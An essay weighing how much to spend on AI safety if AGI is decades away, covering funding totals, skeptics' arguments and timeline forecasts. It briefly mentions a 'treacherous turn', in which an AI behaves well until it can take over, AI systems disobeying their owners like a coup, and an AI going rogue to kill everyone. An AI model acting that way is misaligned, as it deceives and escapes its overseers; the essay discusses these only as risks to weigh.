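# How much to spend on AI safety if AGI is decades away

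## The question and the sums involved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Many people who study it, and some of the companies trying to build it, think its arrival could lead to catastrophe. A small field of research, testing and policy work exists to make that less likely. How much to spend on this work depends on how bad and how likely the catastrophe would be, and perhaps on how soon AGI will arrive.

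Suppose two people, Mara and Tom, both think that if AGI arrives, there is a 5% chance it leads to a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Mara expects AGI in about 10 years and Tom expects it in about 50. Should Tom want to spend less than Mara on preventing the catastrophe? If so, should he want to spend slightly less, a fifth as much, or close to nothing?

The 5% is their conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school about the economist Charles Jones, describes two ways this might happen. Somebody could use AI to kill everyone, say with an engineered virus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice. Conditional risk is separate from a person's timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the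 year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. A long timeline is one whose median lies 30 to 60 years ahead, so Tom has a long timeline and Mara doesn't. Tom's median of 2076 is compatible with either a 10% or a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, and the risk he faces in the next decade is much higher if the 10% is right.

AI safety spending is money spent on research, testing, standards or policy to reduce the chance of catastrophe from AI. The total is hard to calculate because it is unclear whether some spending fits this definition.

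"How much should Tom spend?" also combines three questions: how much to spend in total before AGI arrives, how much of that to spend now, and what to spend it on. Suppose Mara wants to spend $1 billion a year for ten years, or $10 billion in total. Tom might also want to spend $1 billion a year, but for fifty years, which comes to $50 billion. Or he might want to spend the same $50 billion but only $10 million of it this year, saving nearly all the rest until the 2060s. His beliefs about the risk and the date are the same in both cases. So the claim that a long timeline justifies only modest spending could be about the total or about this year's budget, and each needs a different argument. The case for waiting is a reason to lower this year's budget but not necessarily the total, whereas the case for caring less about distant catastrophes is a reason to lower both.

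Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It has a separate team that plans for transformative AI (a looser term that overlaps with AGI) within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across possible dates. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that most of its work is worth doing even under long timelines. If that is right, Mara and Tom could fund much of the same work and disagree only about the amounts.

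By contrast, one skeptic, in *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, thinks AGI within a decade is highly unlikely and proposes spending "no more than low millions to start with" on academic research into whether AGI would be dangerous at all. The skeptic would add more money if evidence of danger accumulates. The proposal covers this year's budget and the kind of work to fund, but doesn't set an eventual total.

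### What people spend now

Philanthropic grants are the easiest part to count. Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public, lists funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), with figures as of 1 November. These add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The next largest funders in the 2026 figures are the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI; Longview Philanthropy ($200 million), which advises large donors; Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation ($100 million each); and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($64 million).

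Neither sum is exact. Funders give to one another, so some dollars appear twice. For example, Coefficient granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and has its own row. The 2026 column also mixes grants already made with grants that funders hope to make. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation still hadn't published a list of those grants. The 2026 sum could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars.

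Government money is harder to total. Manifund describes some public programmes but gives no budgets for the state institutes that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, but some of that money comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, and nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge with CAISI, the AI centre at the federal standards agency. Its current cycle offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI. Figures like these cover outside research but not what the institutes spend on their own staff and testing, so the philanthropic sum understates the world's spending by at least that much.

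AI laboratories may spend as much on their own safety work as all the grants combined. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share listing gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). But the company did report that safety took 6% of its AI research and development compute in a sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $0.36 billion, or roughly $0.7 billion a year, which is more than all the philanthropic grants on Manifund's list for 2025.

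This calculation is crude. It extrapolates from one week to a whole year, it relies on Anthropic's own view of what counts as safety, and the 6% and the $5.93 billion may not cover quite the same activities. It also leaves out salaries, and including them would raise the figure. But even if the true figure is half as large, a total that leaves out the laboratories misses a great deal of spending.

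For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan about $750 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Analysts cited in Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the third quarter alone at $207 billion. Expected safety grants are about 0.25% of the planned total for the year.

That ratio of four hundred to one overstates the imbalance between AGI development and AGI safety, because much of the hardware has nothing to do with building AGI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A narrower comparison, within Anthropic, shows a much smaller but still large imbalance. The sample week implies about sixteen dollars of other research compute for every dollar of safety compute.

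### Why the totals differ

Even for one funder in one finished year, there are several defensible estimates of AI safety spending. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund. Manifund gets $409 million by adding a second Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks. The figures also change. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks this autumn, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

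Annual spending totals also depend on whether they count commitments or payments. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and a tally of commitments can count it all in the year of the decision. Manifund cites reporting that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September and had paid out nearly $200 million.

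Estimates of work in progress are even less reliable. A summer edition of the same digest, posted on the forum LessWrong as *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), doubled about half a year's growth in Longview's running total, which gives roughly $350 million for 2026. The November edition's figure is $200 million.

Older figures can mislead badly. One widely quoted kind of comparison sets a tiny present budget against an enormous ideal one, as *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) does. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) It uses an estimate of "just over $100m" for the whole world in 2024, but Coefficient alone committed $168 million that year.

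The deeper disagreement is about what counts as AI safety spending. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, mostly to causes outside AI safety on any definition, with health a major focus. Its "AI resilience" programme sounds more relevant, but Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) says it covers model safety, the protection of young users, and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. Preparing for a natural pandemic may be an excellent use of money, but it does very little to reduce the risks from AGI.

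It is also unclear how much of other funders' money counts as spending on AI safety. Macroscopic's $100 million has to cover animal welfare and the welfare of AI systems as well as the prevention of misuse. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support off-switches and liability laws for AI, but also AI healthcare technology. The laboratories' work is hard to classify for a different reason. Training that stops a model from misbehaving also makes it a better product, so a company would pay for some of it even if it weren't worried about catastrophe.

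In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, the skeptic objects that typical AGI safety projects rest on unproven beliefs: that AGI will come from deep learning, that it will come soon, and that its goals will be alien to ours. The skeptic would rather pay credentialed researchers to find out whether any of this is true. Some current spending seems to fit that preference, at least in subject. Epoch AI, for instance, collects data on how fast AI is advancing, which bears directly on when AGI might arrive. Coefficient Giving reports recommending a grant to Epoch AI of $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, which is several times what the skeptic would start with for the whole subject.

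### What counts as modest or heavy

Advocates have much larger sums in mind. Coefficient's AI grantmakers write in a spring 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. They say the main obstacle is a shortage of people to find and vet projects, and that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Jones's figure of at least 1% of US GDP, which Impatient_Longtermist puts at about $290 billion a year, is larger still.

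The table compares these sums. It uses $29 trillion for US GDP, the figure implied by Jones's 1%, and $118 trillion for world GDP, the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The $3 million stands for "low millions", and the $10 billion stands for tens of billions spread over a few years.

| Yearly sum | What it represents | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
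|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | The skeptic's starting budget | 0.00001% | 0.000003% |
| $0.57 billion | Philanthropic grants, 2025 | 0.002% | 0.0005% |
| $1.85 billion | Philanthropic grants expected, 2026 | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| $10 billion | What advocates hope to deploy | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| $290 billion | Jones's 1% | 1% | 0.25% |
| $750 billion | Capital spending of four technology companies, 2026 | 2.6% | 0.6% |

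On this scale, a budget is modest if it is millions or tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide, and heavy if it is several billion or more. Current spending is in between and rising quickly toward the heavy end. Jones's figure for the United States alone is still about 160 times current spending, compared with the 3,000 times that Impatient_Longtermist calculated from the 2024 estimate.

Limiting the whole field to the skeptic's few million dollars would mean cutting this year's grants by more than 99%. Someone with a long timeline who thinks the 2025 level of $0.57 billion was about right is, in ratio terms, much closer to the advocates than to the skeptic. That sum is about 190 times the skeptic's budget and about one-eighteenth of the advocates'.

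The pool of money may also grow soon. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their IPOs. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. A twentieth of Berger's $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, enough to double the grants funders expect to make in 2026.

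## The skeptic's argument, premise by premise

The case for spending only modestly on a distant AGI has five premises:

1. Dangerous AGI is very unlikely in the next decade or two.
2. Averting a harm that is decades away is worth less today than averting the same harm now.
3. Money spent now buys little safety, because nobody knows how engineers will build AGI.
4. People alive later will be richer and better informed, and they will still be able to act in time.
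5. Other dangers already exist, and money does more good against them.

The conclusion is that people should spend modestly on AI safety now and spend more if evidence of danger grows. Three skeptics have each defended part of this argument, but none uses all five premises.

Yarrow Bouchard's essay *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, published on the blog Strange Cosmos in May 2026, proposes starting with a budget in the low millions. She accepts that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies some precaution. She would keep the budget small because she thinks that AGI isn't coming soon, that nobody knows how it will work, and that the same money will achieve far more once somebody does (premises 1, 3 and 4).

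Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a similar case and adds that AI will improve gradually enough for people to see trouble coming. He still wants some spending. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that somebody always has to know enough about the problem to notice when it's time to work on it. He thought 100 people would probably be enough to think about AI problems that haven't appeared yet, and that even 10 might be. If each person costs $200,000 a year, that is $2 million to $20 million a year, close to what Bouchard wants.

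The best-known version of the argument comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and later became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. He repeated the line at a conference the next year, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

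### The premises about the date

Premises 1 and 2 are directly about when AGI will arrive. All three skeptics think it is far off, but they differ a lot about how far. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at "much less than 0.01%". Ng said in 2015 that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Hanson estimated in 2019 that AGI was at least a century away. He knew that AI researchers usually say 40 or 50 years, but he didn't trust that answer because they give dates about twice as far off when asked when most people will lose their jobs. He gave more weight to their reports of how far their own specialties had come in 20 years.

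Tom, whose median estimate for AGI is 2076, only partly agrees with these skeptics. If he gives AGI even a 1% chance of arriving by 2036, his estimate is more than a hundred times Bouchard's. Her premise is therefore much stronger than "AGI is probably decades away", and someone with an ordinary long timeline can't simply adopt her conclusion.

None of the three argues that averting a distant harm is worth less. That premise comes from how economists and governments usually compare costs and benefits in different years. They reduce the value of a future benefit by some percentage for each year of delay. This makes preventing a distant catastrophe less valuable, but only a very high rate makes it nearly worthless. Mara, who expects AGI 40 years sooner than Tom, wants to spend $1 billion a year. If spending should be proportional to the discounted benefit, Tom would need a rate of about 16%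 a year to justify reducing her budget to $3 million. Governments use much lower rates.

### The premises about design, warning and other causes

Whether anyone knows how engineers will build AGI is a separate question from how soon they will build it. Physicists have known roughly how a fusion power plant would work for decades, but nobody has built one that sells electricity. Tom might similarly expect AGI to come from today's neural networks after fifty years of hard engineering, so he would have a fairly good idea of what to study despite his long timeline. Mara might think that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, but that somebody will have it by 2030. She would have much less idea of what to study, even though her timeline is short.

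Bouchard thinks people today know almost nothing about how AGI will work. She compares funding AGI safety now to paying philosophers in the 1920s to prevent social media addiction, or to worrying about atomic bombs in the 1890s. She thinks work on today's chatbots is modestly useful now but won't apply to AGI, because AGI won't meaningfully resemble them. But she can already say more about AGI than anyone in the 1920s knew about social media. She expects it to run on computers and probably to use some kind of connectionist architecture, meaning a network of many simple connected units, as today's AI systems do.

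Bouchard is more convincing when she says that a donor can't choose which projects to fund on precaution alone. If someone asks for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching* could reduce the risk from AGI, "just in case" isn't a good enough reason to pay. Whether AGI is 5 years away or 50, the donor also needs some reason to think the project would help.

Hanson explains why knowing the design matters. Engineers make a nuclear plant safe by going through everything that could go wrong, and every pair of things, and then changing the design to fix the worst cases. They can't do this with an abstract idea of a plant. Ng, by contrast, treats distance as the cause of the ignorance. He told Splinter that evil AI is "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Distance and ignorance may usually go together, but then the date is only indirect evidence of how much researchers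 know, and anyone who can check that directly doesn't need the date.

Later people can act in time only if they get some warning of the problems AI will cause. Hanson has written more about this than Bouchard or Ng. His 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a future in which many competing firms sell AI of similar quality, the AI gradually improves, and people fix most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to the right places, the taxi firm would notice and replace it. If an AI that runs a company or an army stopped obeying the owners, that would be a kind of coup, and people already have ways of preventing coups. Meanwhile, donors could invest the money they would have spent on safety research and have much more of it once they know what to study.

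This argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away. If Hanson is right that AI will improve gradually and give plenty of warning, Mara could wait for a while too. If he is wrong, even a very long timeline might not justify waiting. Hanson himself gives the example of AGI that is 200 years away on average but could appear all at once in any year with equal probability. The chance of AGI would then be 0.5% next year and about 5% over the next decade. He told AI Impacts that half a percent is "pretty high" and that in this case people had better do something.

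In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's interviewers, attributes a lot of his disagreement with the AI risk community to his long timelines. The timelines clearly matter to him, but the 200-year example suggests that his belief in gradual progress matters at least as much.

Hanson argues that progress will be gradual because most innovation consists of many small improvements. For example, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, equally so in every academic field, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. This is decent evidence against one team suddenly leaping ahead of the rest. It is weaker evidence that people will have time to react, because smooth progress can still be very fast. Hanson separately assumes that AI won't improve faster than customers can put it to use, and he offers much less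 support for that.

Whether other dangers deserve the money more depends on how they compare with AI, and the answer could go either way however far off AGI is. Ng complains in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that fear of killer AI makes leaders "misallocate resources to address a phantom", and he would rather they dealt with job losses. Hanson worries more about attention than money. He thinks people who care about the long-term future should divide their effort among possible futures roughly by probability, with some extra for the extreme ones, and that AI catastrophe gets far too large a share. He also fears that decades of false alarms will teach the public to ignore a real one. Neither compares AI safety with work on nuclear or biological weapons, which would be a harder test for AI safety than a comparison with job losses.

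The plan to spend more if evidence of danger grows depends on somebody looking for that evidence. Bouchard compares her proposal to NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids, and to monitoring volcanoes and viruses. These are good examples of gathering information first, but a space telescope costs far more than a few million dollars, so the comparison supports her priorities better than it supports her budget.

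Bouchard also doesn't say how much evidence would justify, say, ten times as much spending. Hanson is a little more specific. He suggests keeping a list of the hard problems that AI can and can't yet handle, and building up a research field once experts judge that AI is close.

### The case for AI safety when AGI seemed decades away

Bouchard presents the people who want to spend billions as expecting AGI within a decade. But some of the best-known arguments for AI safety come from people who thought AGI was much further off.

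Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. People wouldn't just reply that they would leave the lights on, but the four scientists thought the world was treating AI more or less that way. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, used the analogy again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME describes that version, the aliens email 30 to 50 years before they arrive and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

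Russell's own timeline was even longer. In his Overcoming Bias review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson quotes Russell's estimate of about eighty years. Russell thought there was some breathing space because AGI still needed several major breakthroughs. He told the Carnegie Council in 2020 that nobody yet knew how to make machines that plan over long timescales or build new concepts on top of old ones.

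He still wanted to start, because when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the problem arrives. He asks whether we would say it was too soon to worry if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a distant problem can't be urgent, but it works less well against someone who thinks there is nothing useful to do yet. People know what an asteroid is and roughly how to push one off course. Hanson objects that the AI warning is more like hearing that some "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time, and he thinks the best response to such a warning is usually to save resources and learn more. Russell's aliens are a fairer comparison than his asteroid, since nobody would know much about them either. People would probably still prepare for the aliens, but much of the early work would be trying to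 learn about them, which is close to what Bouchard wants to do about AGI.

The early requests for money were also small or vague. The 2014 article names no sum, and its main complaint is that little serious research happens outside a few non-profit institutes. Russell's book approvingly quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that skeptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary work. Hanson would accept more people than that.

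But Hanson points out that Russell also wants a much bigger change, which is for AI researchers to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that learn what people want. This would be an enormous change for the field, though most of the cost would probably fall on AI developers rather than on a safety budget. So Russell is an example of someone with a long timeline who thought the problem was urgent, but not of someone who wanted to spend billions on AI safety.

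The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has made an argument that could support spending billions on AI safety. Global Disconnect quotes his calculation that cutting existential risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. The figure is so large because so many people could live in the future, and the date of AGI hardly affects it. But the same calculation would support almost any project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction, so it doesn't show how much to spend on AI safety.

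In his 2022 essay, Hanson writes that Bostrom's book and the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety advocate, predict that AGI will arrive in unusually large jumps. If they are right, waiting for a warning is risky however far away AGI is.

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* makes an argument that is easier to apply. It compares the risk from AI with the military risks that the United States already spends heavily to reduce, and it counts catastrophes up to 2100 rather than in the next decade. It assumes that the military risk is smaller than an 8% chance of an event that kills one person in ten, or an expected loss of 0.8% of the population. Tom thinks there is at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 5% chance that AGI would then kill nearly everyone. On these numbers, the expected loss from AI is about 2.5% of the population, roughly three times the military figure, even though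 Tom doesn't expect AGI until 2076.

This comparison is a reason to take heavy spending seriously if AGI is decades away, but it isn't enough to justify that spending. The military risk may be low partly because the United States spends so much to reduce it. A budget should depend on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, and Tom might think a dollar spent on AI safety today does very little. He could also accept the comparison and still prefer to spend most of the money in the 2050s.

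### Why a short timeline isn't enough either

Someone who expects AGI very soon could still see little reason to spend heavily on safety if they think AGI is unlikely to do much harm. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. He is optimistic about AI risk partly because he doubts the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over. His doubt is about conditional risk, so it applies equally to an AGI built next year and one built in 2076.

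Ng now makes an argument of this kind too. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a US Senate forum in late 2023, he estimates the chance that AI takes over and wipes out humanity in the next 100 years. He gives a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves killing everyone, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to succeed. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million.

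Suppose Mara accepted this figure but still expected AGI in ten years. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, fewer than road accidents cause every day. Unless she gave great weight to future generations, she would have no good reason to spend $1 billion a year on the problem, however soon she expected AGI.

Ng's figure is sensitive to errors in the three numbers behind it, and he presents it as an illustration of the method rather than a firm estimate. If each number is ten times too low, the risk is a thousand times higher, or 1 in 10,000. The second number may also depend on the first. If companies train their leading AI systems in similar ways, whatever makes one go rogue might also stop the others from raising the alarm. Ng now wants the government to give agencies such as the Department of Energy more money to improve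 the estimates, whereas in 2015 he thought there was nothing productive to do.

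## What a forecast of 30 to 60 years says about the next decade

The skeptic's first premise, that dangerous AGI is very unlikely in the next decade or two, does not follow from a long timeline. Someone with a median of 45 years could put most of the earlier half of their probability in the 2060s, or spread it fairly evenly from next year onwards. The near tail, the chance of AGI in the next ten or twenty years, is higher if they spread it evenly.

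All three timelines in this table have a median of 45 years. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

| Shape of the timeline | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 25 years | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 14% | 27% | 32% | 7 to 150 years |
| Lognormal, spread 0.8 | 3% | 16% | 23% | 16 to 125 years |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 years | 0.02% | 0.6% | 2% | 32 to 58 years |

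A constant yearly chance of AGI fits the view that AGI needs one unpredictable insight, which could come next year or next century. The chance of still having no AGI after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/45), which means about a 1.5% chance of AGI each year. On this view, how long we have already waited has no bearing on how much longer the wait will be.

The lognormal curve suits someone who thinks AGI requires a lot of work but doesn't know how much. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so AGI is as likely to arrive in less than half the expected time as it is to take more than twice that time. With a spread of 0.8, AGI has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 20 and 100 years. The chance of AGI within ten years is only 3%, because the work would have to go at least 4.5 times as fast as expected.

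The normal curve is a bell curve in years. It suits a builder who has put up many similar towers and can estimate closely when the next one will be ready. Nobody has built AGI before, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that it will take 45 years, give or take ten.

The chance of AGI in the next decade depends more on the shape of the probability curve than on its median. With a constant yearly chance, moving the median from 60 years to 30 raises the ten-year chance only from 11% to 21%. At Tom's conditional risk of 5%, the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1 in 140 with the constant yearly chance, 1 in 670 with the lognormal curve and 1 in 86,000 with the normal curve. The justified budget therefore depends on the curve, whatever averting a catastrophe is worth in money.

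One way to choose a shape for the probability distribution is to ask how many breakthroughs AGI still needs. Suppose each breakthrough has a constant yearly chance of arriving, nobody can start on one until the previous one has arrived, and the median time for the whole sequence is 45 years. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 14% if it needs one breakthrough, 5% if it needs two, 2% if it needs three, and 0.4% if it needs five. So someone who thinks, as Russell did, that several major ideas are missing has a good reason to think AGI is unlikely in the next ten years.

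But this reasoning gives a much higher chance than Bouchard's estimate of "much less than 0.01%". With a median of 45 years, the ten-year chance would be as low as 0.01% only if AGI needed about ten breakthroughs in a row. For the chance to be that low with three breakthroughs, the median would have to be more than 300 years. The calculation also assumes that research doesn't speed up. If AI helps find the missing ideas, they could come much closer together.

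### What forecasters expect in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of an April and May survey of the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

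The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a median of 2050, but the 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. By the same arithmetic, they imply 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at around 2057. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

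The panel's median forecast for AGI is 2057, which is 31 years away and only just counts as a long timeline. The panel also gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within 13 years, and a smooth curve fitted to its answers gives a 10% to 15% chance by 2036. Its forecast therefore supports a long timeline but not the skeptic's first premise.

AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses.

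The forecasting site Metaculus has a shorter timeline. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for what it calls the first general AI system. Scott Alexander's is similar. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects dramatic change much sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a milestone on the way to AGI rather than AGI itself, but someone who expects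 it in 2027 is unlikely to expect AGI to take another 30 years.

The forecasters changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

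### Who still expects to wait 30 to 60 years

Fewer people hold long timelines than used to. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as its example of someone at the long end of the debate. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, only 19 years away. Ord takes his explanation of this shift from *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

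Toner explains that before ChatGPT came out, people with short timelines thought AGI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all, and thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Now many people with long timelines say 10 or 20 years, the same forecast that used to be an argument for starting immediately.

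Many of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expect to wait 30 years or more for AGI. AI researchers also give much later dates when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. They don't expect a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2098, which is beyond even Tom's horizon.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more skeptical than the researchers at leading companies about AI causing explosive growth by improving itself. It is hard to know which group to trust, because people at the companies see systems that nobody else has seen but have also bet their careers on fast progress.

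Alexander expects AGI soon, but he lists reasons it could take much longer. Improving AI at the top of the human range might be harder than at the bottom, because there is less training data at the top. AI might need a kind of continuous learning or memory that current workarounds can't replace. A shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow research more than he expects. He allows for AGI after 2045 mainly because he might be fundamentally wrong about everything.

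He also separates the date when AI could do most knowledge work from the date when it actually does half of all knowledge work. He thinks the gap is as likely as not to be ten years or more. Some people with long timelines may be thinking of the second date. The first matters more for safety spending, because a company could lose control of a dangerous system before many customers were using it.

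The belief that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough is another possible reason to expect a long timeline, but many researchers who hold it don't expect one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 52% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% must have said both. The poll is small, but it shows that Mara isn't unusual in believing both that an idea is missing and that the timeline is short.

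### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Ord thinks most people shouldn't have a short timeline or a long one. They should have a broad one, and he gives two reasons.

Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. To be confident, you would have to think there is very little chance that your peers see the matter more clearly than you do, but this happens about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all of their evidence well.

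The other reason is that each expert is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known people with a short timeline. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts on the institute's panel comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even Tom's favourite expert would probably not tell him to plan for a single date.

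Ord's own timeline for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If the later half of his distribution is roughly lognormal, his forecast implies about a 30% chance that transformative AI is more than 30 years away. He could therefore agree both with a skeptic that AGI may well be decades away and with Mara that it could easily come in the next ten years. He thinks a lot of arguments about timelines are between people describing different parts of the same distribution.

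Suppose Tom has a lognormal timeline with a median of 50 years and a spread of 0.8, which gives him about a 2% chance of AGI within ten years. He then decides there is a one in five chance that Mara, whose median is 10 years, is right. His chance of AGI within ten years rises to four-fifths of 2% plus one-fifth of 50%, or about 12%. His median falls only to about 40 years (if Mara's curve has the same spread as his), so he would still say that AGI is probably decades away.

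If Tom instead gave Mara a one in a hundred chance of being right, his estimated chance of AGI within ten years would stay below 3%. So Ord's argument is strongest for people who think those who disagree with them are about as well informed as they are. Bouchard doesn't think people with short timelines are as well informed as she is, so it gives her little reason to change her mind.

Taking other people's views into account may also change little for someone who has already considered them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ord's essay says that it made their distribution of AGI arrival dates only a bit wider, moving their median later but also raising their chance of AGI arriving very soon.

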